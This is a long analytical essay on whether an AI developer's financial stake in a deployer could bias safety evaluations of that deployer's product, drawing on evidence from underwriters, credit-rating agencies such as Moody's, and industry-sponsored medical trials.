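Some economists would expect ownership to make a developer more careful, because an owner shares the losses from the deployer's mistakes. Suppose a repair would cost the developer $10 million and save the deployer an expected $50 million in lost value. A developer with no stake will pay for the repair only if it expects to lose more than $10 million in fees and reputation by not making it. A 2% stake would add $1 million to the developer's expected gain from the repair, while a 60% stake would add $30 million, enough to justify the repair by itself.

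Large shareholders also have more reason to monitor managers, because they get enough of the benefit to justify the expense, according to research reviewed in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015). They can also put pressure on managers by threatening to sell. But large shareholders sometimes use their influence for private gain at the company's expense. In one study the paper cites, large blocks of shares sold for about 20% more than the ordinary price, presumably because buyers hoped to gain from control.

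Inside knowledge strengthens the case. *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006) reviews the theory for banks that both lend to a company and sell its securities to the public. A bank learns a lot about a company by lending to it, so it can vouch for the company more reliably and cheaply than an outsider can. A developer that supplies and part-owns a deployer has a similar advantage. An outside tester might spend weeks trying to reproduce a failure that the developer could find in its logs in an afternoon.

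A bank that knows a company well may still mislead investors about it, but fear for its reputation might keep it truthful. In a model by Puri that the survey describes, investors remember what a bank does, so a bank that knowingly sells a bad company's securities makes money once and then loses future business if investors notice. Developers have a great deal of future business to lose, so the same fear could seriously restrain them too.

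Santos (1998) argues in *Commercial Banks in the Securities Business* that a conflict of interest does harm only if someone has both the incentive and the opportunity to exploit it. The opportunity usually comes from monopoly power, information the other party lacks, or the other party's naivety. A sensible buyer who suspects a conflict can pay less or go elsewhere. A developer's stake therefore doesn't always lead to harm, but buyers of AI may be less able to protect themselves, because the developer usually knows far more about its model than a hospital or law firm does.

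The argument for ownership also applies more strongly to fixing faults than to reporting them. An owner will often lose the least money by fixing a fault without disclosing it, which avoids the immediate fall in value and removes most of the later risk. In the medical-notes example, this would make future patients safer, but doctors who used the tool last month would not know to check their notes, and other companies that use the same model would not know to look for the fault. Ownership could therefore improve a product while making its published safety record less accurate.

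### Harms that fall on outsiders

A developer that owns a stake in a deployer bears a share of the deployer's losses, but those losses may be much smaller than the harm the product causes. Suppose a product recommends wrong doses that do $100 million of harm to patients, but the deployer loses only $10 million in compensation and lost sales. Preventing the harm would cost the developer $20 million. A developer with a 60% stake would save $6 million on its shares by doing so, and even a sole owner would save only $10 million, so neither has enough financial reason to act. If the deployer had to pay for all the harm, the 60% owner would save $60 million and would have a financial reason to prevent it.

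A larger stake brings the developer's interests closer to those of the deployer's other shareholders. It brings them closer to patients' interests only to the extent that the deployer loses money when patients are harmed, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Limited liability weakens this link further, because a developer with $2 million of shares in a start-up can normally lose at most $2 million on them, whether a fault injures ten people or ten thousand.

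Banking regulation rests partly on the same reasoning. Santos notes that one bank's failure can spread to other banks and damage the wider economy. Shareholders may lose their entire investment when a bank fails, which gives them a very strong incentive to prevent failure, but governments still supervise banks because much of the damage falls on other people.

The argument for ownership should be strongest when the people harmed are also the paying customers. A law firm that receives bad advice from an AI product can cancel its contract, sue and warn other firms. The argument should be weakest for victims who have no dealings with the deployer, such as people whose data is stolen through a flaw in software the deployer's AI wrote.

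### When investors could see the conflict

Finance has plenty of evidence on whether a financial interest distorts professional judgement. Some of it is reassuring, especially the research on underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds to investors and, by doing so, partly vouch for those securities.

Before 1933, American commercial banks could lend to a company and also underwrite its securities. As Drucker and Puri describe, a bank that knew a borrower was in trouble could sell the borrower's bonds to the public and have the borrower use the proceeds to repay the bank's loan. Congress accepted that banks had abused their position and passed the Glass-Steagall Act to separate the two businesses.

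Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this story by comparing securities underwritten by commercial banks with those underwritten by investment banks, which did not generally make loans. They found no evidence that commercial banks had fooled the public into buying bad securities. According to Santos, the commercial banks' securities were of higher quality and defaulted less often than comparable ones. Default is a crude measure, since a bond can lose much of its value without defaulting, but other studies of prices reached similar conclusions. In a 2006 survey of the field, Drucker and Puri found little support in general for the idea that banks exploited the conflict, although some studies of 1990s bonds have found more defaults among those underwritten by commercial banks' subsidiaries.

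Investors seem to have protected themselves against the conflict by paying less for the securities. In *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), Kroszner and Rajan compared two ways banks organized their underwriting before 1933. Some used an in-house department, close to the staff who made the loans, while others set up a separate affiliate with its own capital. The in-house departments underwrote what looked like better companies and safer securities. They still got lower prices than the affiliates did, apparently because investors trusted a bank's word less when its lending and underwriting staff worked closely together. Many banks moved to affiliates during the 1920s, and regulation does not seem to explain the change.

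These banks were mostly creditors of the companies they vouched for. A lender mainly wants its money back, while a shareholder also gains if the company does very well. Gompers and Lerner's *Conflict of Interest in the Issuance of Public Securities* (1999) is closer to the case of an AI developer with a stake. It examines companies' first sales of shares to the public (initial public offerings, or IPOs) in which the underwriter already owned part of the company through a venture capital subsidiary. In the long run, these shares did at least as well as shares whose underwriters had no such stake, although investors had demanded a bigger discount to buy them. The banks' venture arms also tended to back companies that outsiders could value fairly easily, which gave investors less reason for suspicion.

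Many of the big venture capital firms in Japan were subsidiaries of securities firms, which could also underwrite the shares of companies their subsidiaries had backed. *Institutional affiliation and the role of venture capital*, a 1999 study of Japanese IPOs, found that companies with venture capital backing did better in the long run than other companies only when their backers were foreign-owned or independent. This may mean that independent investors chose or supervised companies better, but it does not show that the securities firms misled anyone.

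### When the judgement was an opinion

Analysts and rating agencies have a worse record. Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and found 214 "buy" recommendations in the year after each IPO, 112 from analysts at the bank that had led the IPO and 102 from analysts at other banks. A year after the recommendation, shares recommended by the lead bank's analysts had done 5.3% worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, while those recommended by other banks' analysts had done 13.1% better.

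The gap shrank from 18.4 to 15.5 percentage points after the researchers allowed for company size, timing and industry. The adjusted figure is only just statistically significant, so the exact size is uncertain. But for 12 of the 14 main banks, recommendations did worse when the bank had led the IPO than when it hadn't, so a difference in skill between banks cannot explain the result.

The timing of the recommendations was suspicious too. Shares recommended by the lead underwriter's analysts had fallen by 1.6% relative to similar companies in the previous 30 trading days, whereas those recommended by other analysts had risen by 4.1%. Banks may have been trying to prop up clients whose shares were doing badly. Prices rose by 2.7% around a recommendation from the lead underwriter and by 4.4% around one from another bank, which suggests investors were somewhat sceptical of the lead underwriter,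 although the difference could be due to chance. If investors were sceptical, they weren't sceptical enough, given how the shares did afterwards.

The study also counts against the idea that inside knowledge makes a conflicted assessor more accurate. The lead underwriter had investigated the company before selling its shares, so its analysts should have known more than their competitors, but their recommendations were worse. They may still have been sincere, since companies tend to choose the bank with the highest opinion of them, and its analysts may go on believing in the company long after others have changed their minds. The same could happen at a developer, which presumably invests in a deployer because it already thinks well of it. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between sincere optimism and the banks' business interests as the explanation, and 23 chose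 business interests. Such a small survey of opinion can't settle what the analysts believed.

The analysts' conflict also came from fees rather than ownership. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that a bank may want to please a company it hopes to win as a client, as well as one it already serves. A developer without a stake can likewise want to please a deployer that it hopes will switch from a competitor's model.

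The best evidence that ownership itself can distort a judgement comes from Moody's, a credit-rating agency that rates how likely companies are to repay their debts. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. They also held shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favourably than its competitors S&P and Fitch did.

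Their 2015 draft covers 9,550 new bonds and compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bond, which removes the effect of most differences between the companies. Moody's rated bonds from companies important to its two big shareholders 0.467 notches higher, relative to S&P, than other bonds. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. The draft estimates that a full notch saves a company 0.26 percentage points of interest, or about $400,000 a year on an average bond. At that rate, the favourable treatment was worth roughly $190,000 a year per bond.

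Moody's was also slower to downgrade the related companies, taking 71 days longer than S&P when both agencies eventually made the same downgrade. The timing of upgrades did not differ significantly. An AI developer that took an extra 71 days to acknowledge a fault in a portfolio company's product could leave many more people exposed to it, even if its final report was accurate.

Several other results point towards ownership as the cause. The favourable treatment increased with the size and length of the shareholder's investment in the rated company, and it was greater for companies owned by Berkshire Hathaway, which held more of Moody's than Davis did. It was also more likely at the boundary between investment-grade and riskier bonds, where a better rating was especially valuable. Before Moody's was listed, it did not favour the same investors' companies. There was no sign that Moody's knew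 something S&P didn't, since the favoured companies had no lower predicted risk of default. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a separate study, estimated how Moody's would have rated Berkshire's companies if it had not been listed, and also found persistently inflated ratings.

Moody's told the Financial Times that coincidental ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". The studies document no instruction from Berkshire or Davis, and analysts may have favoured these companies without being asked. Most of the evidence also comes from one agency and two shareholders, so the thousands of bonds provide less information than thousands of independent cases would.

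*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that Moody's ratings became more generous to companies in general after the company's 2000 listing, and more so to clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. The later study compares the shareholders' companies with others that Moody's rated in the same years, so a general loosening of standards shouldn't explain its result. It therefore suggests that ownership can add to the influence of fees.

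Moody's shared an investor with the companies it favoured but owned no shares in them. The closest parallel in AI is a developer and a deployer with a common investor, as Anthropic and some of its customers have in Menlo Ventures. A developer that owns a stake in a deployer gains directly from judging it favourably, so its incentive might well be stronger than Moody's was.

### Why the findings differ

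Investors who distrust an underwriter can demand a lower price for the new shares or bonds it sells. The bank and its client then pay for the conflict of interest, which gives them a reason to reduce it. Investors can't demand a lower price for an analyst's recommendation, so each has to guess how much of it to believe. Credit ratings are even harder to ignore because, as Kedia and colleagues explain, regulators used them to decide what money-market funds could hold and how much capital insurers needed. Companies therefore had reason to want a good rating from Moody's even if investors doubted its accuracy, and Moody's had less to fear from a damaged reputation.

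Underwriters could also choose their clients. A bank worried about looking conflicted could underwrite only the stronger companies, or those that outsiders could value easily, and the evidence suggests that many did. Those securities may have performed well because banks handled the conflict by avoiding the cases where it would have been worst. Moody's rated a large part of the bond market and had less freedom to avoid such cases.

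Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the methods detect bias. Studies of underwriters mostly compare different companies' securities, which requires assuming that the companies were otherwise similar. The Moody's study compares two agencies' ratings of the same bond on the same scale, so it can detect a difference of half a notch. A comparison of default rates could easily miss a distortion that small.

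AI safety evaluations look more like ratings and recommendations than like underwriting. A hospital that buys a note-taking product gets no discount to offset the model developer's stake in the supplier, and may not know about the stake. A developer has some of an underwriter's freedom, because it chooses which deployers to invest in and could limit itself to those whose products outsiders can easily check. But independent testers rarely play the role of S&P by publishing their own verdict on the same version of the same product. Researchers would therefore currently have little chance of noticing if a developer were slightly too lenient toward its portfolio companies.

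## How sponsors influence the results of medical trials

Researchers have a better chance of noticing such leniency in medicine, because companies, governments and universities often test the same drugs. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as another drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), so any large difference between the groups should come from the treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that, since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing company-funded trials with others. Most measure what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. A few also look at the personal finances of the people who ran the trials, including whether they owned shares.

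### Company funding and favourable results

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane graded the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low.

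An AI safety evaluation is more like research on a drug's harms than research on its benefits, but the review could pool only four papers on harms. In the pooled estimate, sponsored studies reported reassuring results 1.37 times as often as other studies. The confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report such results much more often than others, or much less often.

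Cochrane also checked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality. Reviewers usually score a trial on a standard list of possible flaws, such as unsound random assignment, staff being able to foresee which treatment the next patient would get, many patients dropping out, and planned outcomes missing from the report. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on all of these. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and staff who is getting which treatment. A careful reader using this checklist would therefore probably trust a sponsored study at least as much as an independent one, and would miss whatever makes its results more favourable.

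The link between sponsorship and positive results varies between fields. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022), a review of trials of drugs made from living cells, found that 85% of company-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67% of the rest. The link is less clear in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not.

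### Whether companies simply fund better drugs

Companies may just choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. A drug company normally pays for a large trial only after earlier tests look promising, whereas a university might test a drug with little chance of success. Company trials would then succeed more often even if everyone ran them perfectly. The Cochrane figures can't rule this out because they mix trials of many different drugs.

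*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs with different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funders. Three trials is a very small number, but Wyeth's skill at choosing drugs can't explain the difference, since both sets of trials tested the same two drugs.

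The full analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For antidepressants, Oostrom measured the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. In trials of paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug and 31% of those on placebo improved this much, an advantage of 16 percentage points for the drug. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points.

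Oostrom then combined such comparisons by expressing them all in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results typically vary. On average, a drug beat the weakest treatment in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17, about half of that average advantage. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to perform best in its trial.

This design removes two kinds of selection that Oostrom found. Companies fund more effective drugs, and they test them against weaker competitors. But two trials of the same pair of drugs can still differ in other ways. In the paroxetine example, even patients on placebo did better when the maker was involved, which suggests that those trials had different patients or gave them better care.

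Timing is another possible problem, because sponsored trials of a given pair came about four years earlier on average. A drug may win approval partly through lucky early results and then look worse later, whoever tests it. When Oostrom allowed for the time since approval, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14, so such luck seems to explain only a small part of it. Allowing for dose, length, size and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness barely changed the effect. Oostrom had no data on some other possible factors, such as how willing patients were to keep taking their pills.

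When companies funded all the trials of a pair of drugs, the effect rose to 83% of a typical drug's advantage, presumably because each company wanted its own drug to look better. This result is the hardest to explain by selection. Selection probably explains some of the gap in the Cochrane review, but it can't explain all of it, at least in psychiatry. Other fields may differ, because a psychiatrist or psychologist scores the patient's mood in these trials, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test does. The effect for antipsychotics alone was also not statistically significant.

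### Choosing the comparison and the patients

A sponsor can influence a trial's result before any patient enrols, by choosing what to compare the new drug with. Suppose the new drug and the best existing drug each help 50 patients in 100, and a placebo helps 35. A trial against the placebo would show the new drug to be 15 percentage points better, while a trial against the existing drug would show no improvement. Both trials would be honest and would pass a standard quality check, but a company selling the new drug has a reason to prefer the placebo trial.

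Oostrom measured the strength of each comparison drug by how well it had done in other trials. Sponsored trials of a given drug used comparisons that were 0.13 standard deviations weaker. This is in addition to the 0.17 effect, which Oostrom calculated only among trials with the same comparison. In the review of biologic drugs, the gap between company-funded and other trials was smaller when trials were split by type of comparison. It was 89% against 80% among trials with a placebo or no comparison treatment, and 85% against 71% among those with an active drug. Neither gap was statistically significant, which may be because the groups were too small.

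The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. A 1996 review without a sponsor concluded that the herb St John's wort worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Oostrom recounts that critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't expect it to help such people. Both findings could be correct, but someone who read only "St John's wort was not effective" could wrongly conclude that it doesn't help people with milder depression.

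Sponsors can also set an easier target. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Such trials are reasonable when, for instance, the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects, but they also make it easier for a drug that is no real improvement to succeed. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of heart trials, cites evidence that company-sponsored trials are especially likely to report favourable results when they use this design.

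### Choosing what to measure

A trial can measure many things, such as deaths, symptoms, days in hospital or the level of a chemical in the blood, each at several times. Researchers are supposed to name one primary outcome in advance, because the more outcomes they check, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to improve by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers check ten unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that reports whichever measure came out best can therefore make a useless drug look good fairly often without inventing any data.

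A sponsor can also pick an outcome that is easy to improve, such as a surrogate outcome, which stands in for what patients care about. For example, a trial might measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Surrogate outcomes make trials shorter and cheaper, but a drug can improve them without helping the patient. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) cites earlier research in which surrogate outcomes partly explained the favourable results of company-funded trials.

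The evidence is mixed on whether sponsors choose flattering outcomes more often than other researchers do. Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes within published studies. Oostrom's estimate does not capture this practice, because it uses the same outcome for every antidepressant trial, whichever result the original paper emphasised. If sponsors also choose flattering outcomes, readers of the original papers would see a larger effect than the one Oostrom measured.

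### Publishing the good results

A company that runs several trials can mislead readers by publishing only the favorable ones, even if it didn't influence any of the results. Suppose it tests a useless drug four times, and by chance patients on the drug do 6 points better than those on placebo, then 2 points better, 1 point worse and 7 points worse. The average difference is zero, but if the company publishes only the first two trials, the drug appears to have an average benefit of 4 points. A checklist of flaws in trial methods can't detect this problem, because both published trials may be flawless.

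Researchers can detect selective publication when a regulator holds records of all the trials. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration with those in medical journals. According to Sismondo, positive trials were much more likely to appear in the journals, and companies often published the same positive results more than once, which made the drugs look considerably more effective than they were. Similar research on trials submitted to the Swedish regulator found the same pattern.

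*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) cites an analysis of 546 drug trials in which 54% of government-funded trials were published within two years of finishing, compared with 32% of those fully funded by companies. This delay favours a company's product only if bad results are more likely to stay unpublished, and Oostrom's data suggest that they are. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points. For drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the increase was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

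Oostrom estimates that selective publication could explain most of the sponsorship effect. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that researchers had found reduced the effect by 20%. Many more are probably missing, since the data included results for only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials. If roughly three trials are missing for every one available, and they resemble the unpublished ones already found, publishing every trial would shrink the effect by about 90%. Under a more cautious assumption, it would shrink by about half. These are rough calculations with large margins of error.

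A change in journal rules gives some support to this account. From July 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients, which makes it easier to notice when a trial's results are never published. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 after it. Attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

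### Interpreting the results

A Cochrane review found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results 17% less often than those of independent studies (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%). If 90 in 100 independent papers drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75 in 100 sponsored papers would. The estimate is based on only six papers. Such mismatches matter because most doctors don't have time to check a paper's conclusions against its tables.

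In the worst cases, sponsors misrepresent a trial's results. According to the plea agreement that Fugh-Berman describes, GlaxoSmithKline hired contractors to write an article claiming that paroxetine was safe and effective for depressed adolescents. The trial had failed on both its primary and secondary outcomes. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle this and other allegations. Sismondo gives the similar example of Forest Laboratories, whose employees published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data could not support.

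The divide is starker in laboratory research on whether erythropoietin, a drug for anaemia in cancer patients, might help tumours grow. In 32 of 34 studies by researchers without company funding, the drug set off signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten studies by researchers whom the drug's makers funded or employed reported such signals. Most of the independent researchers concluded that the drug might make cancers more dangerous, and none of the company-backed researchers did. Fugh-Berman notes that the effect on human tumours remained an open question. The two groups may have used different cells or doses, which could explain some of the disagreement, but it seems unlikely that those differences would happen to match the funding so closely.

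Researchers without a sponsor also exaggerate, because an exciting paper helps their careers. The study of heart trials found misleading presentation in 14% of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and cites another study that found misleading presentation in 57% of abstracts. Both figures include trials with all kinds of funding.

### Paying for a trial and controlling it

Newer reviews suggest that company funding itself affects results less than the funder's role in the trial does. These reviews compare trials that address the same medical question, which is fairer than counting favourable results. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight such studies covering 2,725 trials. It calculated a ratio that falls below 1 when company-funded trials show larger benefits.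 The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear effect of company funding.

The result changed when the researchers separated the studies by what they had examined. For company funding as such, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). For trials in which the funder was at high risk of influencing the work, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning those trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12%. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, trials at high risk of such influence would find a cut of about 30%. The researchers had planned this split in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they asked for confirmation because the result conflicts with earlier findings.

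Some of that confirmation may come from COMFIT, a larger project that has collected 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, uses about a fifth of these trials and reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for company funding in general. The study of heart trials found a ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of its trials had no company funding, so there were few to compare the others with.

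These effects are much smaller than Oostrom's. One likely reason is that competitors may have paid for some of the company-funded trials. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored only if its own maker was involved, whereas grouping all companies together lets opposing biases partly cancel out. Comparing trials of the same question also hides any advantage a company gains by choosing a convenient question.

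Companies that fund trials usually control them as well. Sismondo estimates that 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for a fee, and the rest to independent researchers. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that company analysts worked on 47% of the 600 trials and did all the analysis in 21%. Company staff were authors on 59% of the papers but first authors on fewer than 5%, so a reader who checked only the first name would rarely notice them.

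Of the 409 trials in that study with any company funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's product. This may be weak evidence of sponsor influence, because trials often become famous when a treatment works, so the most cited ones would tend to show good results whoever funded them. The lack of data sharing is more worrying. Only one of the 303 trials funded entirely by companies had made its data available to others, compared with 15 of the other 297. Companies did publish their trial plans more often than other funders.

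*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* now asks authors to state who funded a trial and exactly what the funder did in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Sismondo would go further and question whether "conflict of interest" is the right term. It suggests an independent researcher with divided loyalties, but a drug company that designs, analyses and writes up its own trial is pursuing its own interests. An AI developer that does its own testing of a product from a company it finances is in much the same position, while an outside tester hired by the developer has a conflict of interest in the usual sense.

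### Researchers who own shares

*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) checked a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013 for payments from the drug's maker to the first and last authors. The drug succeeded in 78% of the trials whose authors had such a tie and in 52% of the others. After adjustment for who had funded the trial, the odds of success were still 3.57 times as high with a tie (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7).

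That result suggests personal money matters separately from research funding. The ties ranged from travel expenses to full-time jobs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. About 10% of the lead researchers owned shares, but Ahn and colleagues did not analyse them separately. Companies may also seek out the researchers who are best at running successful trials.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado did separate shares from other ties. They examined 509 trials (coincidentally the same number as Oostrom) published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and 2015, and recorded the ties that authors had declared. The table gives the odds of a favourable result with each tie, before and after adjusting for the other ties and for funding.

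| Tie | Odds ratio on its own | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| Personal fee | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
| Employment | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| Share ownership | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| Company funding only, compared with non-profit funding | 2.74 | 1.02 (0.57 to 1.82) |

After the adjustment, only share ownership was still clearly linked to favourable results. The odds ratio was 3.53, which means that if 40% of trials without a shareholding author had favourable results, about 70% of trials with one would. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that this is because a good result can raise the share price, while a researcher often keeps a fee whatever the trial finds.

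A simpler comparison of the published counts also shows the link with shares among trials with the same type of funder. Companies were the only funders of 148 trials, half of which had an author with shares. Of those 74 trials, between 73% and 82% had a favourable result, compared with between 43% and 53% of the other 74. These are ranges because seven more trials with shareholding authors had mixed funding, and the counts don't show how many of those had favourable results.

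There are several reasons to be careful with this finding. Company employees were authors on 76% of the company-funded trials, and employees often receive shares as part of their pay, so the adjustment has to separate company funding from share ownership, which usually go together. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado urge caution on this point. They recorded only whether an author had shares, so someone with $500 of stock counts the same as a founder. They also note that earlier research on heart trials had found no such link. The table in their paper also appears to contain at least one error, since the counts for mixed funding imply an odds ratio of about 1.09 but the paper gives 2.51.

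The biggest weakness is that different trials tested different drugs. Shareholding authors may be more common at large, listed companies, which can afford to drop weak drugs early. Oostrom's method deals with that problem but puts shareholders, employees and grant recipients in one group. A future study could avoid both problems by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs with and without shareholding authors. Until then, the Moody's research is better evidence that ownership itself distorts judgement, and the medical results are only consistent with that conclusion.

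### Drug trials and AI evaluations

A developer can influence tests of a portfolio company's product in the same basic ways that a drug company can influence a trial. It can compare the company's legal assistant with a weak competitor, test it on easy questions, publish only the best of several results, or write a summary more favorable than the results justify. Medical AI should be a natural field for measuring whether this happens, but the available comparisons are small. For instance, Husarek and colleagues' review of fracture software included far too few company-funded studies to detect an effect as large as the one Nejstgaard and colleagues found.

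Selective publication may be easier in AI. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, and a drug company has to recruit patients and deal with regulators, so other people usually know the trial took place. A developer can test a language model overnight, change the instructions and run the test again, and nobody outside the company needs to know how many attempts came before the published score. AI also has no archive of unpublished tests like the one that let Turner and colleagues find the missing antidepressant trials.

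But low costs also make AI tests easier for outsiders to check. Few universities can afford to repeat a large drug trial, but an outside researcher can often repeat an AI test for a tiny fraction of the price. The researcher can do this only if the developer publishes the questions and the deployer keeps the tested version of its product available.

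## Safety evaluation of AI products when the developer has a stake

Anyone repeating a safety evaluation has to know whether it tested a model or a finished product. A model evaluation puts questions directly to the model. A product evaluation also covers what the deployer has added, such as instructions to the model, documents and a user interface, and sometimes how people use the product. A product can fail even if its model did well in tests, and a well-designed product can catch many of its model's mistakes.

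AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, shows how much a deployer adds to a model. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI credits Penda with building it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that a test of GPT-4o alone would have missed. Early versions gave too many red alerts about missing details, which can teach clinicians to ignore alerts. Then, when many clinicians started using the tool at once, it slowed down so much that Penda had to rewrite part of the code.

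A financial stake in a deployer gives the developer a reason to care about the deployer's product tests as well as its own model tests, and may give it some influence over the product tests.

| Step | What a developer with a stake could influence | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Topics, difficulty, product version and competitors | The published tests, but not the ones left out |
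| Setting the pass mark | How bad an answer must be to count as a failure, and how many failures are acceptable | The pass mark, but rarely whether it came before the results |
| Probing for failures | The testers' time, skill and access | Sometimes the number of attempts |
| Grading | Who or what grades the answers, and with what instructions | The method, and occasionally the graded answers |
| Publishing | Which results to report, when, and in what words | The final score |

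### Choosing the tests

Bansal and Maini warn that a company such as Scale AI, which ranks its own customers' models, has an incentive to pick questions that favor those models. Rankings can also favor customers by accident if the same experts write the training data and later judge the models' answers. Bansal and Maini didn't see this effect in Scale AI's rankings at the time, but they propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their ties to developers. A developer with a stake in a product could bias its tests in the same way, even unintentionally. After working with Harvey on case law, OpenAI's staff might write legal tests about case law, and Harvey's product would probably do well on them.

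OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised a similar concern. The research organisation Epoch AI created the problems and disclosed OpenAI's support in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI kept some problems and solutions back but gave OpenAI access to most of them, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on what it received. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders who saw only the first score would have overestimated the released model.

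A model can score much higher on a test if it has seen similar questions in advance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer that shared its safety test questions with a company it finances could make that company's product look much safer than it is, even if the questions were good.

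### Pass marks and persistence

The same results can count as a success or a failure depending on the pass mark. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and couldn't score the remaining case. None of the scored outputs failed if only harmful ones count as failures, but 14% failed if anything below a 4 counts. Both standards are reasonable, so a developer could choose the more flattering one without saying anything false. Publishing the pass mark before the test would prevent the developer from choosing it to fit the results.

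A small test can miss fairly common failures. A tool that gives harmful advice in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 99 cases without a failure (0.97⁹⁹). Testing more cases gives a more reliable result but is also more likely to reveal an embarrassing failure, so a developer with a stake has some reason to stop early.

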